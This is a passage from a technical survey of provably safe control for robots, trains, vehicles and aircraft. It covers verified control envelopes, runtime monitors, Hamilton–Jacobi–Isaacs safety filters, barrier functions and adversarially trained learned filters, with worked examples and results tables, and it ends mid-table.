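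Some problems require the agent to switch actions. In one benchmark, a robot moves left along a corridor of width $2R$ that ends in a wall. Just before the wall, a second corridor of the same width leads down. The robot moves at a constant speed $V$ and cannot stop, so it has to turn down at the opening, and no single action keeps it safe in the first corridor. It travels up to $VT$ metres between decisions, so it is sure to make a decision in front of the opening only if $VT < 2R$. CESAR finds this condition by allowing the agent one switch. CESAR can allow more switches, up to a fixed number, but a car that has to circle a race track at constant speed would need infinitely many.

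To show that nothing safe is missing, Kabra and colleagues look at the game from the opponent's side and prove that the opponent can force a violation from every state outside the computed region. They tested CESAR on eight problems:

| Problem | Time to find the envelope (s) | Time to check it (s) | Needs switching | Shown to be optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 14 | 9 | no | yes |
| Sled | 20 | 8 | no | yes |
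| Intersection | 49 | 44 | no | yes |
| Parachute | 46 | 8 | no | no |
| Curvebot | 26 | 9 | no | no |
| Coolant | 49 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Corridor | 20 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Power station | 26 | 17 | yes | yes |

KeYmaera X confirmed that all eight envelopes were safe. The two without a proof of optimality have differential equations that CESAR could not solve exactly, so it had to approximate. CESAR searched for the envelopes automatically, but the researchers tested optimality by hand.

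### Two monitors from one proof

A proof about the model does not yet apply to a real train with a learned controller. Writing the learned policy into the model is rarely practical. Platzer estimates that doing so for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, would have produced a program with about half a trillion cases. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks each step while the system operates, testing whether some run of the model leads from the values before the step to the values after it. Checking this directly would be too slow, so the theorem prover reduces the test to arithmetic in advance, and the running system only has to insert numbers.

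The method produces a controller monitor, which checks a proposed action before it takes effect. For the train, with $a^+$ as the proposed acceleration, it comes to

$$a^+ = -B \;\vee\; (a^+ = A \wedge G).$$

If this is true, the proof covers the action, and the invariant will hold through the next period provided that the physics follows the model. If it is false, the system discards the action and brakes. It can do so in time because the command has not yet reached the motors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) makes this point about control decisions in general.

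The model monitor checks the proviso about the physics. After $t^+$ seconds it compares the measured position $x^+$ and speed $v^+$ with the model, and also repeats the check on the action:

$$0 \le t^+ \le T, \quad v^+ = v + a^+ t^+ \ge 0, \quad x^+ = x + v t^+ + \tfrac{1}{2} a^+ (t^+)^2.$$

Suppose the rails are wet and the brakes slow the train by only 0.6 metres per second squared instead of 1. The controller monitor correctly accepts the command to brake. A second later the train is moving at 19.4 metres per second instead of 19, and the model monitor reports a mismatch. By then the train may already be too close to stop. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether a deviation of limited size could break the invariant during the next period. The model monitor also needs some tolerance, since no measurement fits an equation exactly.

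Mitsch and Platzer explain that monitoring the invariant alone, though simpler, fails because once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that braking will help.

A mismatch between a system and its model is not always dangerous. Platzer proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so it violates both monitors even though it stays below that height.

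The controller monitor uses only the values before and after a decision, so the controller can be a neural network, as in the highway driving study *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the monitor can serve as a pre-shield. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses it to filter the agent's list of actions and extends the idea to agents that start with several possible models. Fulton and Platzer's earlier method, justified speculative control, lets the agent choose actions outside the list once the model monitor's check has failed.

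### What proofs gain over tables, and what they cost

The train's guard contains $A$, $B$, $T$ and $e$ as symbols, so one proof covers every train and every stretch of track that fit the model. A table of winning states would need new entries for each combination of values, so 100 values each for $A$, $B$ and $T$ would make it a million times larger. The proof also holds for unlimited time and space, including infinitely long corridors.

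A shield computed numerically, by dividing a continuous system into cells, can have a rigorous guarantee if its abstraction includes every real behaviour. Kabra and colleagues argue in *CESAR* that numerical shields lack rigorous guarantees because of this division. Their criticism holds for tools that estimate the transitions between cells by simulation. Numerical methods can also handle motion that is hard to analyse with formulas. The algebra behind CESAR can become extremely slow as formulas grow. One benchmark exceeded a 20-minute limit until the researchers simplified the formulas at intermediate steps, which cut the time to 26 seconds.

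Language models are now reducing the expert labour that has been the main burden of this approach. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, had GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X, read the error messages, summarise what it had learned and try again. They chose five problems that the prover's own automation could not solve, one of which had taken a human expert three days. The system proved all five, each within eight runs and a budget of 24 dollars, and also found control envelopes for four of them. Without the summaries, it proved only two.

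In one of these problems, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can release more animals of both kinds, but the opponent decides how long it must wait between releases. The department wins by raising both populations to the point where births and deaths balance, because the populations then stay constant however long the wait. The proof covers waits of any length, whereas a benchmark with the same equations at a 2025 competition for verification tools covered only 3.64 units of time.

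KeYmaera X checks every proof, so a mistake by the language model cannot produce a false theorem, but people still have to check that the theorem describes the real system. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) points out that such proofs assume known positions for all relevant objects, accurate equations of motion and a complete list of the actions available to other agents.

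## Safety filters from Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations

A train's stopping distance gives a simple formula for its winning region. A drone in gusty wind, or a pair of aircraft that can both turn, usually has no such formula. Control engineers instead compute, for every state, the largest safety margin that the machine can be guaranteed to keep from then on. The winning region is the set of states where this margin is zero or more, and the safety filter keeps the machine inside it.

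### The game and its value

The system moves according to

$$x' = f(x, u, d),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the agent's control and $d$ is the disturbance, the opponent's input, which stays within the set $D$. Unlike the players in the train game, both sides can change their inputs at any instant.

A function $l(x)$ measures the current safety margin, often as the distance to the nearest unsafe state. It is negative in unsafe states. The safety value function is

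$$V(x) = \inf_{\beta}\, \sup_{u(\cdot)}\, \inf_{t \ge 0}\, l(x(t)),$$

where $u(\cdot)$ is the agent's control over time and $\beta$ is the opponent's rule for responding to it. In words, $V(x)$ is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent tries to keep that margin large and the opponent tries to make it small. If $V(x)$ is 3 metres, the agent can be sure of always staying 3 metres from danger. If $V(x)$ is negative, the opponent can force a violation.

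The equation for $V$ follows from looking one short time step $\Delta t$ ahead. The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest margin after the step, so

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d \in D} V\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta t\big) \Big\}.$$

This is the backward search for finite games, with margins in place of the labels "safe" and "losing". Over a short step, $V$ changes by about $\nabla V \cdot f\, \Delta t$, where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of $V$. Subtracting $V(x)$ from both sides and letting the step shrink gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation for an unlimited time horizon:

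$$0 = \min\Big\{ l(x) - V(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d \in D} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \Big\}.$$

Neither term in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If $V$ is below $l$, the most dangerous moment is still to come, and $V$ stays constant while both sides play optimally, falls if the agent makes a mistake and rises if the opponent does. If $V$ equals $l$, the margin never has to get smaller than it is now, so the agent has a control that keeps $V$ from falling.

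The equation has solutions other than $V$, such as any constant lower than every value of $l$. Engineers therefore start with a game that has no time left, in which $V = l$, and add time in small steps until the values stop changing. The result can have creases where the gradient does not exist, for example where an agent heading straight for an obstacle could pass it equally well on the left or the right. A generalised notion of solution, the viscosity solution, covers these points.

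### What each player knows

Because the maximum over $u$ stands outside the minimum over $d$, the opponent sees the agent's current control before replying. The agent is like the player who moves first in each round of a finite game. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) formalize this in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* by letting the opponent's input depend on the agent's past and current controls, but not on its future ones.

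Real controllers usually react only to the current state, so a game in which neither side sees the other's current input would describe them better, but it is harder to turn into an equation. Mitchell and colleagues accept the opponent's small advantage because it can make the unsafe region too large but never too small. They point out that the method can be overly pessimistic when $d$ represents an unknown constant in the model, since the opponent may change its value from one moment to the next.

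The advantage often makes no difference. If the control and the disturbance enter $f$ as separate terms that are added together, as a motor's thrust and a gust of wind might, swapping the maximum and minimum doesn't change the result. This property is called Isaacs' condition, and it fails in the earlier example of the robot and the falling crate.

### Braking against an opponent

Suppose a car is approaching another vehicle. The gap between them is $g$ and the closing speed is $v$. The car can brake at up to $b = 6$ metres per second squared, while the other vehicle can add up to $\delta = 2$ metres per second squared to the rate at which the closing speed grows:

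$$g' = -v, \qquad v' = d - u, \qquad u \le b, \quad 0 \le d \le \delta, \qquad l = g.$$

If the car brakes fully and the opponent does its worst, the closing speed falls at the rate $b - \delta$. The gap shrinks by $v^2 / 2(b-\delta)$ before the closing speed reaches zero, so while the vehicles are approaching each other,

$$V(g,v) = g - \frac{v^2}{2(b-\delta)}.$$

This function satisfies the equation. Along any motion it changes at the rate

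$$\nabla V \cdot f = -v + \frac{v\,(u-d)}{b-\delta},$$

which is largest for the agent at $u = b$ and smallest for the opponent at $d = \delta$. With both choices the rate is zero, as it should be while the smallest gap still lies ahead.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs a gap of $100/8 = 12.5$ metres. Without an opponent it would need only $100/12$, or about 8.3 metres. The safe gap grows as the opponent gets stronger, to 25 metres at $\delta = 4$, 50 metres at $\delta = 5$ and 500 metres at $\delta = 5.9$. Once $\delta$ reaches 6, the opponent can cancel the car's braking completely and keep the gap shrinking by 10 metres every second, so no finite gap is safe.

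### The least-restrictive filter

The filter follows from the sign of $V$:

$$u = \begin{cases} \text{the learner's control} & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\[2pt] \arg\max_{u} \min_{d \in D} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, $V$ is 7.5 metres, and the learner may take any action, including accelerating. If the gap shrinks to 12.5 metres at the same speed, the filter brakes fully.

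The rule is safe because the state moves continuously and can leave the winning region only by crossing its boundary, where $V = 0$. The equation guarantees that some control at the boundary keeps $V$ from falling, whatever the opponent does. Inside the region, every control is safe for at least a short time.

In the ideal case, this filter is also the most permissive shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect safety filter as one that changes an action only if the action would immediately take the state out of the largest safe set. The switching rule allows any action while the state is inside that set. At a boundary point where the current margin $l$ is still positive, the equation implies that the best rate of change the agent can guarantee for $V$ is exactly zero. Any control that does not achieve this rate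 could let the state leave the set, so no rule could allow more controls and still guarantee safety.

The agent may have more choice at the edge of the unsafe set, where $V$ and $l$ are both zero. Fisac and colleagues note that a filter could then use the safe control closest to the one the learner chose, but they prefer the control that maximises the guaranteed rate of change of $V$, because it gives the most protection if the model is slightly wrong.

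The ideal case requires an exact $V$, a disturbance that stays within $D$, and a filter that checks the state continuously. A computer that checks the state at intervals has to intervene a little earlier.

### From aircraft conflicts to a learning quadrotor

Mitchell and colleagues proved that the solution of a time-dependent version of the equation describes exactly the states from which the opponent can force a collision within a given time. The existing theory scored a game by its final state, so an aircraft that flew through the other before time ran out would have counted as avoiding a collision. To fix this, they gave the opponent an extra input that freezes the motion, so it can hold the aircraft in a collision until time runs out.

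Their main example has two vehicles that move at fixed speeds and can only steer. One tries to get within a set distance of the other. The state has three dimensions because only relative position and heading matter. For identical vehicles the exact answer is known, and they compared their numerical solution with it at about 240,000 points. The average error was below 3% of a grid cell's width, and the largest error was about one cell width.

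They then applied the model to recorded flight data for about 1,600 cases from the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada. The program reported a conflict whenever one aircraft was in the region from which it could force the other to within five nautical miles. It caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. These cases tested the method as a warning system, since human controllers were keeping the aircraft apart.

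Fisac, Tomlin and colleagues used the same kind of game for a learning quadrotor that had to fly up and down between set heights in a room. Their model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres were the unsafe regions. The disturbance covered all unmodelled forces and was initially bounded at ±1.5 metres per second squared.

In the first experiment, the quadrotor began in mid-air with all the learner's control weights set to zero, so it dropped. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. At first the filter had to intervene repeatedly, which slowed learning because the data contained little information about how the learner's own commands would have worked. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to make the quadrotor climb, and after 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the target heights, one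 of which was only 10 centimetres above the floor. By then the filter intervened only during fast descents.

In the second experiment, the system replaced its initial bound on the disturbance with estimates from flight data. The estimate from the first ten seconds was too optimistic and made the safe region too large. A separate check detected that the measured disturbances were close to the new limits and kept the quadrotor away from the floor until 20 seconds of data had produced a better estimate.

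The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 metres per second squared. The researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. When the model check was off, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was working as designed. With the check on, the system detected the mismatch and the quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air.

### Grids and their limits

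The standard numerical method stores $V$ on a grid that covers the state space. It starts each value at $l$, estimates the gradient from neighbouring points, and works backwards in time until the values converge. The finished filter only has to interpolate between the stored values at the current state.

Size is the obstacle, as with finite games, because each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) model a car on a race track by its position, heading, speed and turning rate. The grid for these five variables has about 159 million points, and a sixth variable with 50 values would raise this to about 8 billion. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues found four or five variables slow but feasible. Wang and colleagues now put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six.

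Within that limit, computers have become much faster. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves the three-dimensional game of two vehicles 112 times per second on a single workstation graphics card. It solves a four-dimensional pursuit game 61 times per second, but only on a coarse grid with 31 points per dimension. With 51 points, one solution takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for most control loops.

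At these speeds a robot could recompute its filter whenever the wind or the road's grip changed, instead of relying on a table computed before the mission. Weekly and Bayen demonstrated the solver by having it assign simulated quadcopters to wildfires. They have not yet tested a robot that recomputes its safety filter while moving.

The numerical error remains on faster hardware and can go in either direction, so a grid method may classify a slightly unsafe state as safe. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain. A designer can allow for the error by making the filter intervene at a small positive value of $V$ instead of at zero.

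For larger systems, engineers split the model into loosely connected parts, use a simpler model, as Fisac and colleagues did, or train a neural network to approximate $V$.

### Abrupt switching and smoother filters

The switching rule can make a machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the car is at the boundary with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the other vehicle is not adding to that speed. Full braking makes $V$ rise at 5 metres per second, because the other vehicle is doing less than its worst. $V$ immediately becomes positive again, so the filter returns control to the learner. If the learner coasts, $V$ falls at 10 metres per second and the filter brakes again. The car alternates rapidly between full braking and none, braking about two thirds of the time. Chattering occurred in the quadrotor's first flight.

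Control barrier functions avoid it by making the filter intervene gradually. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives an overview of the method. A barrier function $h$ is zero or more in a chosen safe set and negative outside it. For systems with an opponent, the control has to satisfy

$$\min_{d \in D} \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge -\gamma\, h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as $h$ does and reaches zero at the boundary. At each moment the filter picks the control closest to the learner's choice that satisfies this condition. If the control and the disturbance enter the equations of motion linearly, a computer can solve this problem quickly enough for real-time use.

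In the braking example, $V$ itself can serve as $h$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the condition becomes $u \ge 6 - 0.4\,V$:

| Gap (m) | $V$ (m) | Braking required by the switching filter (m/s²) | Braking required by the barrier filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 | 15 | none | none |
| 20 | 7.5 | none | 3 |
| 15 | 2.5 | none | 5 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

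Both filters protect the same set of states, but the barrier filter is less permissive because it blocks some safe actions inside that set. A larger $\gamma$ lets the learner get closer to the boundary before the filter intervenes, but makes the intervention more sudden.

Good barrier functions are hard to find because there is no general method for constructing them. Hand-designed ones often protect only part of the winning region or ignore the limits of the controls. For the car on the race track, which has no opponent, Wang and colleagues built one from the distance to the edge of the track. Its supposedly safe set included many states from which the car could not stay on the track, because the construction assumed unlimited acceleration and steering.

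Solving the game avoids this problem. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) changes the Isaacs equation so that its solution can be used in a barrier filter while keeping the original safety guarantee. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for discrete-time systems, the ordinary safety value function is already a valid barrier function for the whole winning region.

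They also compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, too many for a grid, so both filters used a learned approximation of $V$. An opponent pushed the robot's body with up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with the switching filter and in 16% with no filter. Both filters would have been safe from any state in the winning region if $V$ had been exact, but with the approximation, the switching filter intervened so late that small errors in $V$ could cause a fall. Its chattering also often kept the robot from moving forward. The test somewhat favoured the barrier filter, because the opponent was the same learned policy that this filter used to predict the worst push.

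## Safety filters learned by training against an adversary

A four-legged robot can have 36 state variables. A grid with 50 points per variable would need about $10^{61}$ points, far more than any computer could store. A neural network needs much less memory because it represents the safety value function with a fixed number of weights. It can also estimate the value at states not encountered in training, but these estimates can be wrong.

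Engineers can train such a network in two main ways. One is to pick random states and adjust the weights until the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation approximately holds there, which requires the equations of motion. The other is to let a controller and an opponent play the safety game in a simulator and learn the values from the results. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it works even if engineers cannot write down the simulator's equations.

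### The training loop of ISAACS

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train three networks together. The safety critic $Q(x,u,d)$ estimates the smallest future margin if the agent plays $u$ and the opponent plays $d$ in state $x$. The control policy picks $u$ and later serves as the filter's fallback. The disturbance policy picks $d$, such as a push, from the permitted set $D$. Training repeats four steps:

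1. The two policies play simulated games. The program records each state $x$, both moves, the next state $x'$ and its margin $l(x')$.
2. The program moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the target
$$(1-\gamma)\,l(x') + \gamma \min\{\,l(x'),\; Q(x',u',d')\,\},$$
where $u'$ and $d'$ are the policies' choices at $x'$.
3. It adjusts the control policy to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance policy to lower it.
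4. Saved versions of the policies play each other, and a leaderboard ranks them. A controller that beats only the newest opponent, having lost its defence against an older one, therefore ranks low.

Without the discount factor $\gamma$, the target would be the ordinary one-step equation for the safety value function, which has many false solutions. A $\gamma$ below 1 leaves only one solution, so the updates have a definite goal, but it gives less weight to distant danger. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the discounted value is positive if the crash is more than 35 steps away, so the filter would classify the state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the filter would make this error only if the crash is more than 693 steps away.

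### Faster opponents in MAGICS

When two opposing policies are trained at once, each can keep adapting to the other without either settling. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes two changes to prevent this. The disturbance policy learns faster than the control policy, so it stays close to the best response to the current control policy. The critic's update also accounts for how both policies will respond to it.

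Training provably converges if it starts close enough to a local equilibrium, the critic learns slowest, and the opponent learns sufficiently faster than the controller. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the opponent's strategy would make it more dangerous, but a very different strategy might, so convergence does not guarantee that the robot is safe.

In one test, a controller had to swing up a pendulum and balance it while an opponent applied a torque. Against an opponent from ordinary adversarial training, the MAGICS controller won 74.6% of games and an ordinarily trained controller won 53%. With a stronger underlying learning algorithm, their win rates were nearly equal, at 80.75% and 80.25%.

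Wang and colleagues also tested a physical quadruped robot with 36 state variables. They trained its policy in simulation against pulls of up to 50 newtons. Then a person tugged at the robot from different directions. The robot withstood the pulls, while the baseline policy failed even under weaker ones. This demonstration does not guarantee that the policy is robust.

### When the learned opponent is too weak

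The critic learns how dangerous the trained disturbance policy is, and that policy may be weaker than the worst-case opponent. In the earlier braking example, the car needs a gap of 12.5 metres against an opponent of strength 2. If training finds only attacks of strength 1, the computed safe gap is 10 metres, and the filter wrongly treats gaps between 10 and 12.5 metres as safe. A weak control policy makes safe states look dangerous.

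In the pendulum tests, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against the opponent it had trained against, but only 67.4% against one from a simplified version of the method. Testing it only against the first opponent would have overestimated its robustness.

### Simulating the fallback before acting

One fix is to check the fallback during operation instead of relying on the critic's estimate. Before each action, the filter simulates the robot taking that action once and then switching to the fallback. If the simulation ends in a violation, the robot uses the fallback immediately.

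Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac surround the simulated path with a tube meant to contain every path that the permitted disturbances could cause, then check the tube for collisions. If the tube does contain all these paths and the check finds no collisions, the fallback is proven safe for the period the tube covers. But computing such a tube requires reliable bounds on how far the robot can stray from the simulated path.

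Gameplay filters, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead simulate a game between the fallback and the learned opponent. As Oh and colleagues point out, this requires only a simulator that runs faster than real time. The simulation can catch errors in the critic and failures of the fallback, but it misses attacks that the opponent has not learned. It proves safety only if the simulator is accurate and the learned opponent plays the true worst case, and training guarantees neither.

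### Training the network to err on the safe side

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, address the problem during training. Their network learns directly from the equations of motion, so it does not depend on a separately trained opponent, but it can still overestimate safety. With $\tau$ as the time left in the game, the error in the equation is

$$r = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - \max_u \min_{d \in D} \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

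If $r \le 0$ and $V \le l$ everywhere, and $V = l$ when no time is left, then $V$ never exceeds the true value. An earlier method, DeepReach, penalises positive and negative errors equally, so its estimates are often too high. ConDR instead penalises $\max(0, r + \epsilon)$, which pushes $r$ below zero by a margin $\epsilon$. The network's design also ensures that $V \le l$. Because declaring every state unsafe would satisfy these conditions, another penalty discourages values that are lower than necessary.

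Givens and colleagues proved that the exact solution of the shifted problem never overestimates the true value and underestimates it by at most $\epsilon\tau$. A trained network only approximates that solution. In their tests, it broke the conditions at 1% to 3% of sampled points, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and a related method. The safety of the trained filter is therefore an observed result:

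| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, DeepReach | Collisions, ConDR | Interventions, DeepReach | Interventions, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, direct pursuit | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Two aircraft, 3 variables, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, direct pursuit | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
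| Three vehicles, 9 variables, no adversary | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Quadrotor, 13 variables, no adversary | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The table gives collisions as a percentage of runs and interventions as a percentage of time steps. ConDR had fewer collisions than DeepReach in every test. Its intervention rate was at most 0.2 percentage points higher, except with the quadrotor, where it was 1.4% compared with DeepReach's 0.6%. But all the aircraft tests in the table began in states from which an exact filter would have prevented every collision, and ConDR still allowed collisions in up to 7.8% of runs. The versions with three and six variables describe the same kind of encounter, so the higher rates with six suggest accuracy falls as variables are added. In the last two tests, some starting states may have been unsafe.

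For small systems, it is possible to prove that the trained network itself is safe. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) checks two conditions: the network accepts actions only in states that break no rule, and every accepted action leads to a state where the network accepts at least one action. A solver searches for counterexamples, and further training removes any it finds. The method succeeded on four control tasks, but these had only three to six inputs and no opponent.

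### Calibrating a filter with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on test cases to bound its error on the next case. A designer sets aside $n$ cases that the network did not see in training and measures how much it overestimated safety in each. For an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these errors. Then

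$$\Pr(\text{error on a new case} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 cases and $\alpha = 5\%$, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If no errors are tied, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the test cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a fixed source are exchangeable, but successive states of one drive generally are not. Exchangeability also fails if an opponent changes its behaviour after the test.

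In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use this bound to decide when a filter should intervene. They measure how far the learned value exceeds the safety that the fallback achieves in simulation, and subtract $q$ from every estimate. In their highway simulation, a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another, both driving at constant speed. Without a filter, 46% of trials ended in a collision or off the road. With $\alpha = 6\%$, the rate ranged from 2% to 22% across five separately trained filters, each tested in 50 trials.

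The worst filter had the largest correction. Tabbara and colleagues think it intervened so early that its fallback had to act in states unlike those it had trained on. They also note that calibration changes how the car drives and therefore which states it reaches, and this can break exchangeability.

To get around this, they run the finished system on $N$ complete drives and count the failures, $k$. The probability that a new drive is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. Even 1,000 drives without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that at least 99.7% of drives are safe. This guarantee is statistical and covers only new drives from the same distribution as the test drives.

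### Moving the threshold during operation

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, avoid the exchangeability condition by adjusting the filter as it runs. After each step, their filter recalculates the safety of the last action using the new observation and records by how much the original estimate was too high. The current bound $q_t$ is the level that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of these past errors do not exceed. If the latest error exceeds the bound, $\text{err}_t$ is 1, otherwise 0, and

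$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. A lower $\alpha_t$ generally means a larger $q_t$, which raises the safety estimate an action needs to pass the filter. After enough misses, $q_t$ becomes infinite and the fallback takes over regardless of the estimate.

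Gibbs and Candès proved in *Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift* (2021) that under this rule the long-run share of misses approaches $\alpha$, even if conditions change. Huriot and colleagues used this theorem to prove that, in the long run, the next learned safety value stays above the filter's predicted lower bound on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of steps. Neither theorem bounds the number of collisions, because a miss means only that two estimates from the same network disagreed, and an error that affects both equally doesn't count as a miss.

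One test of the filter used a simulated car that had to reach goals between obstacles using camera images. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned safety value was negative on about 287 steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one at $\alpha = 0.1$. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. Both filters therefore kept the car from completing most of the task, and the improvement in safety is based on the network's own estimates.

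### Barrier functions for simulators without equations

The exact safety value function is provably a valid barrier function. To use this result without equations of motion, Oh and colleagues write the filter's condition in terms of the critic:

$$\min_{d \in D} Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta(V(x)).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how much of the current safety value must remain after one step, for example 90%. Searching for the worst $d$ for every possible $u$ would take too long, so a disturbance network that observes $u$ supplies $d$. If this network trained against only one controller, it could miss the best attack on the filter's unusual actions, so it trains against many controllers saved at different stages of several training runs.

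The proof for the learned version establishes only local robustness. If the disturbance policy is locally optimal, an action that passes the check against it also passes against policies with similar weights. On a pendulum simple enough to solve exactly, the learned safe set nearly matched the true one. All 20 test runs stayed safe against a worst-case disturbance computed on a grid, which is a harder test than a learned opponent but does not prove safety.

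### Opponents inside world models

To train a filter against an adversary, an engineer normally has to specify the possible disturbances. This is hard for a task such as sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. A world model is a network trained on recorded camera images and actions to predict what will happen next. It represents each situation as a long list of numbers with no direct physical meaning, so an engineer cannot directly add a disturbance such as a force to it.

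In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) let the opponent change the world model's predictions instead. The opponent can choose any outcome that is close enough to the original prediction and resembles the training data. They set both limits by conformal prediction. For this they use the largest score in each recorded run, because whole runs can be exchangeable even when their individual steps are not. The control and disturbance policies then train against each other inside the world model.

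The filter's accuracy depends on the limits. In a simulated driving task with random shifts in position, removing the check for resemblance to the training data made the filter classify 76% of safe states as unsafe, up from 2%. Halving the permitted distance from the original prediction made it classify 27% of unsafe states as safe, up from 7%.

In experiments with a real robot arm, Seo and Bajcsy changed the friction between an egg and a spatula by covering the spatula with different kinds of tape. Their filter cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. In a simulated block-pouring task, it cut failures from 54% to 19% and raised successes from 44% to 73%.

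The calibration gives a statistical guarantee that the limits cover real outcomes in runs like the recorded ones, but it does not guarantee the reduction in failures, which was only observed. Because training enforces the limits through penalties, the opponent may sometimes exceed them. The opponent also cannot produce outcomes that the world model has not learned to represent.

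## Running a continuous-time strategy in discrete steps

The safety filter for the braking car checks the gap and can change the brakes at every instant. A real controller, however, is a computer that reads its sensors, picks an action and holds it until the next reading, while the vehicle and everyone around it keep moving. Engineers call this a sampled-data system. Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems*, point out that no computer can run the most permissive continuous-time strategy unchanged. That strategy intervenes only at the boundary of the winning region, and the state may cross the boundary between two readings.

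### What half a second costs a train

Suppose a train travelling at $v = 20$ metres per second can brake at $B = 5$ metres per second squared and accelerate at $A = 2$. If it could react at any instant, it could keep accelerating until it had only its stopping distance left, which at this speed is $v^2/2B = 40$ metres. If it must hold each choice for a whole decision period, the guard proved earlier allows it to accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for the full period.

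| Decision period (s) | Distance covered in one period (m) | Stopping distance afterwards (m) | Distance needed (m) | Overshoot if the test is 40 m (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 44.1 | 54.4 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 69.4 | 29.4 |

Suppose the software runs the 40-metre test every half second, and the train has exactly 40 metres left. The test allows the train to accelerate. Half a second later, the train is moving at 21 metres per second with less than 30 metres left, and it needs 44.1 metres to stop. Even with full braking, it passes the end point at about 12 metres per second. Running the test more often on a faster computer would reduce the overshoot but not eliminate it.

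Reacting late is one of four ways in which a strategy can lose its guarantee when a computer runs it:

| Problem | Remedy |
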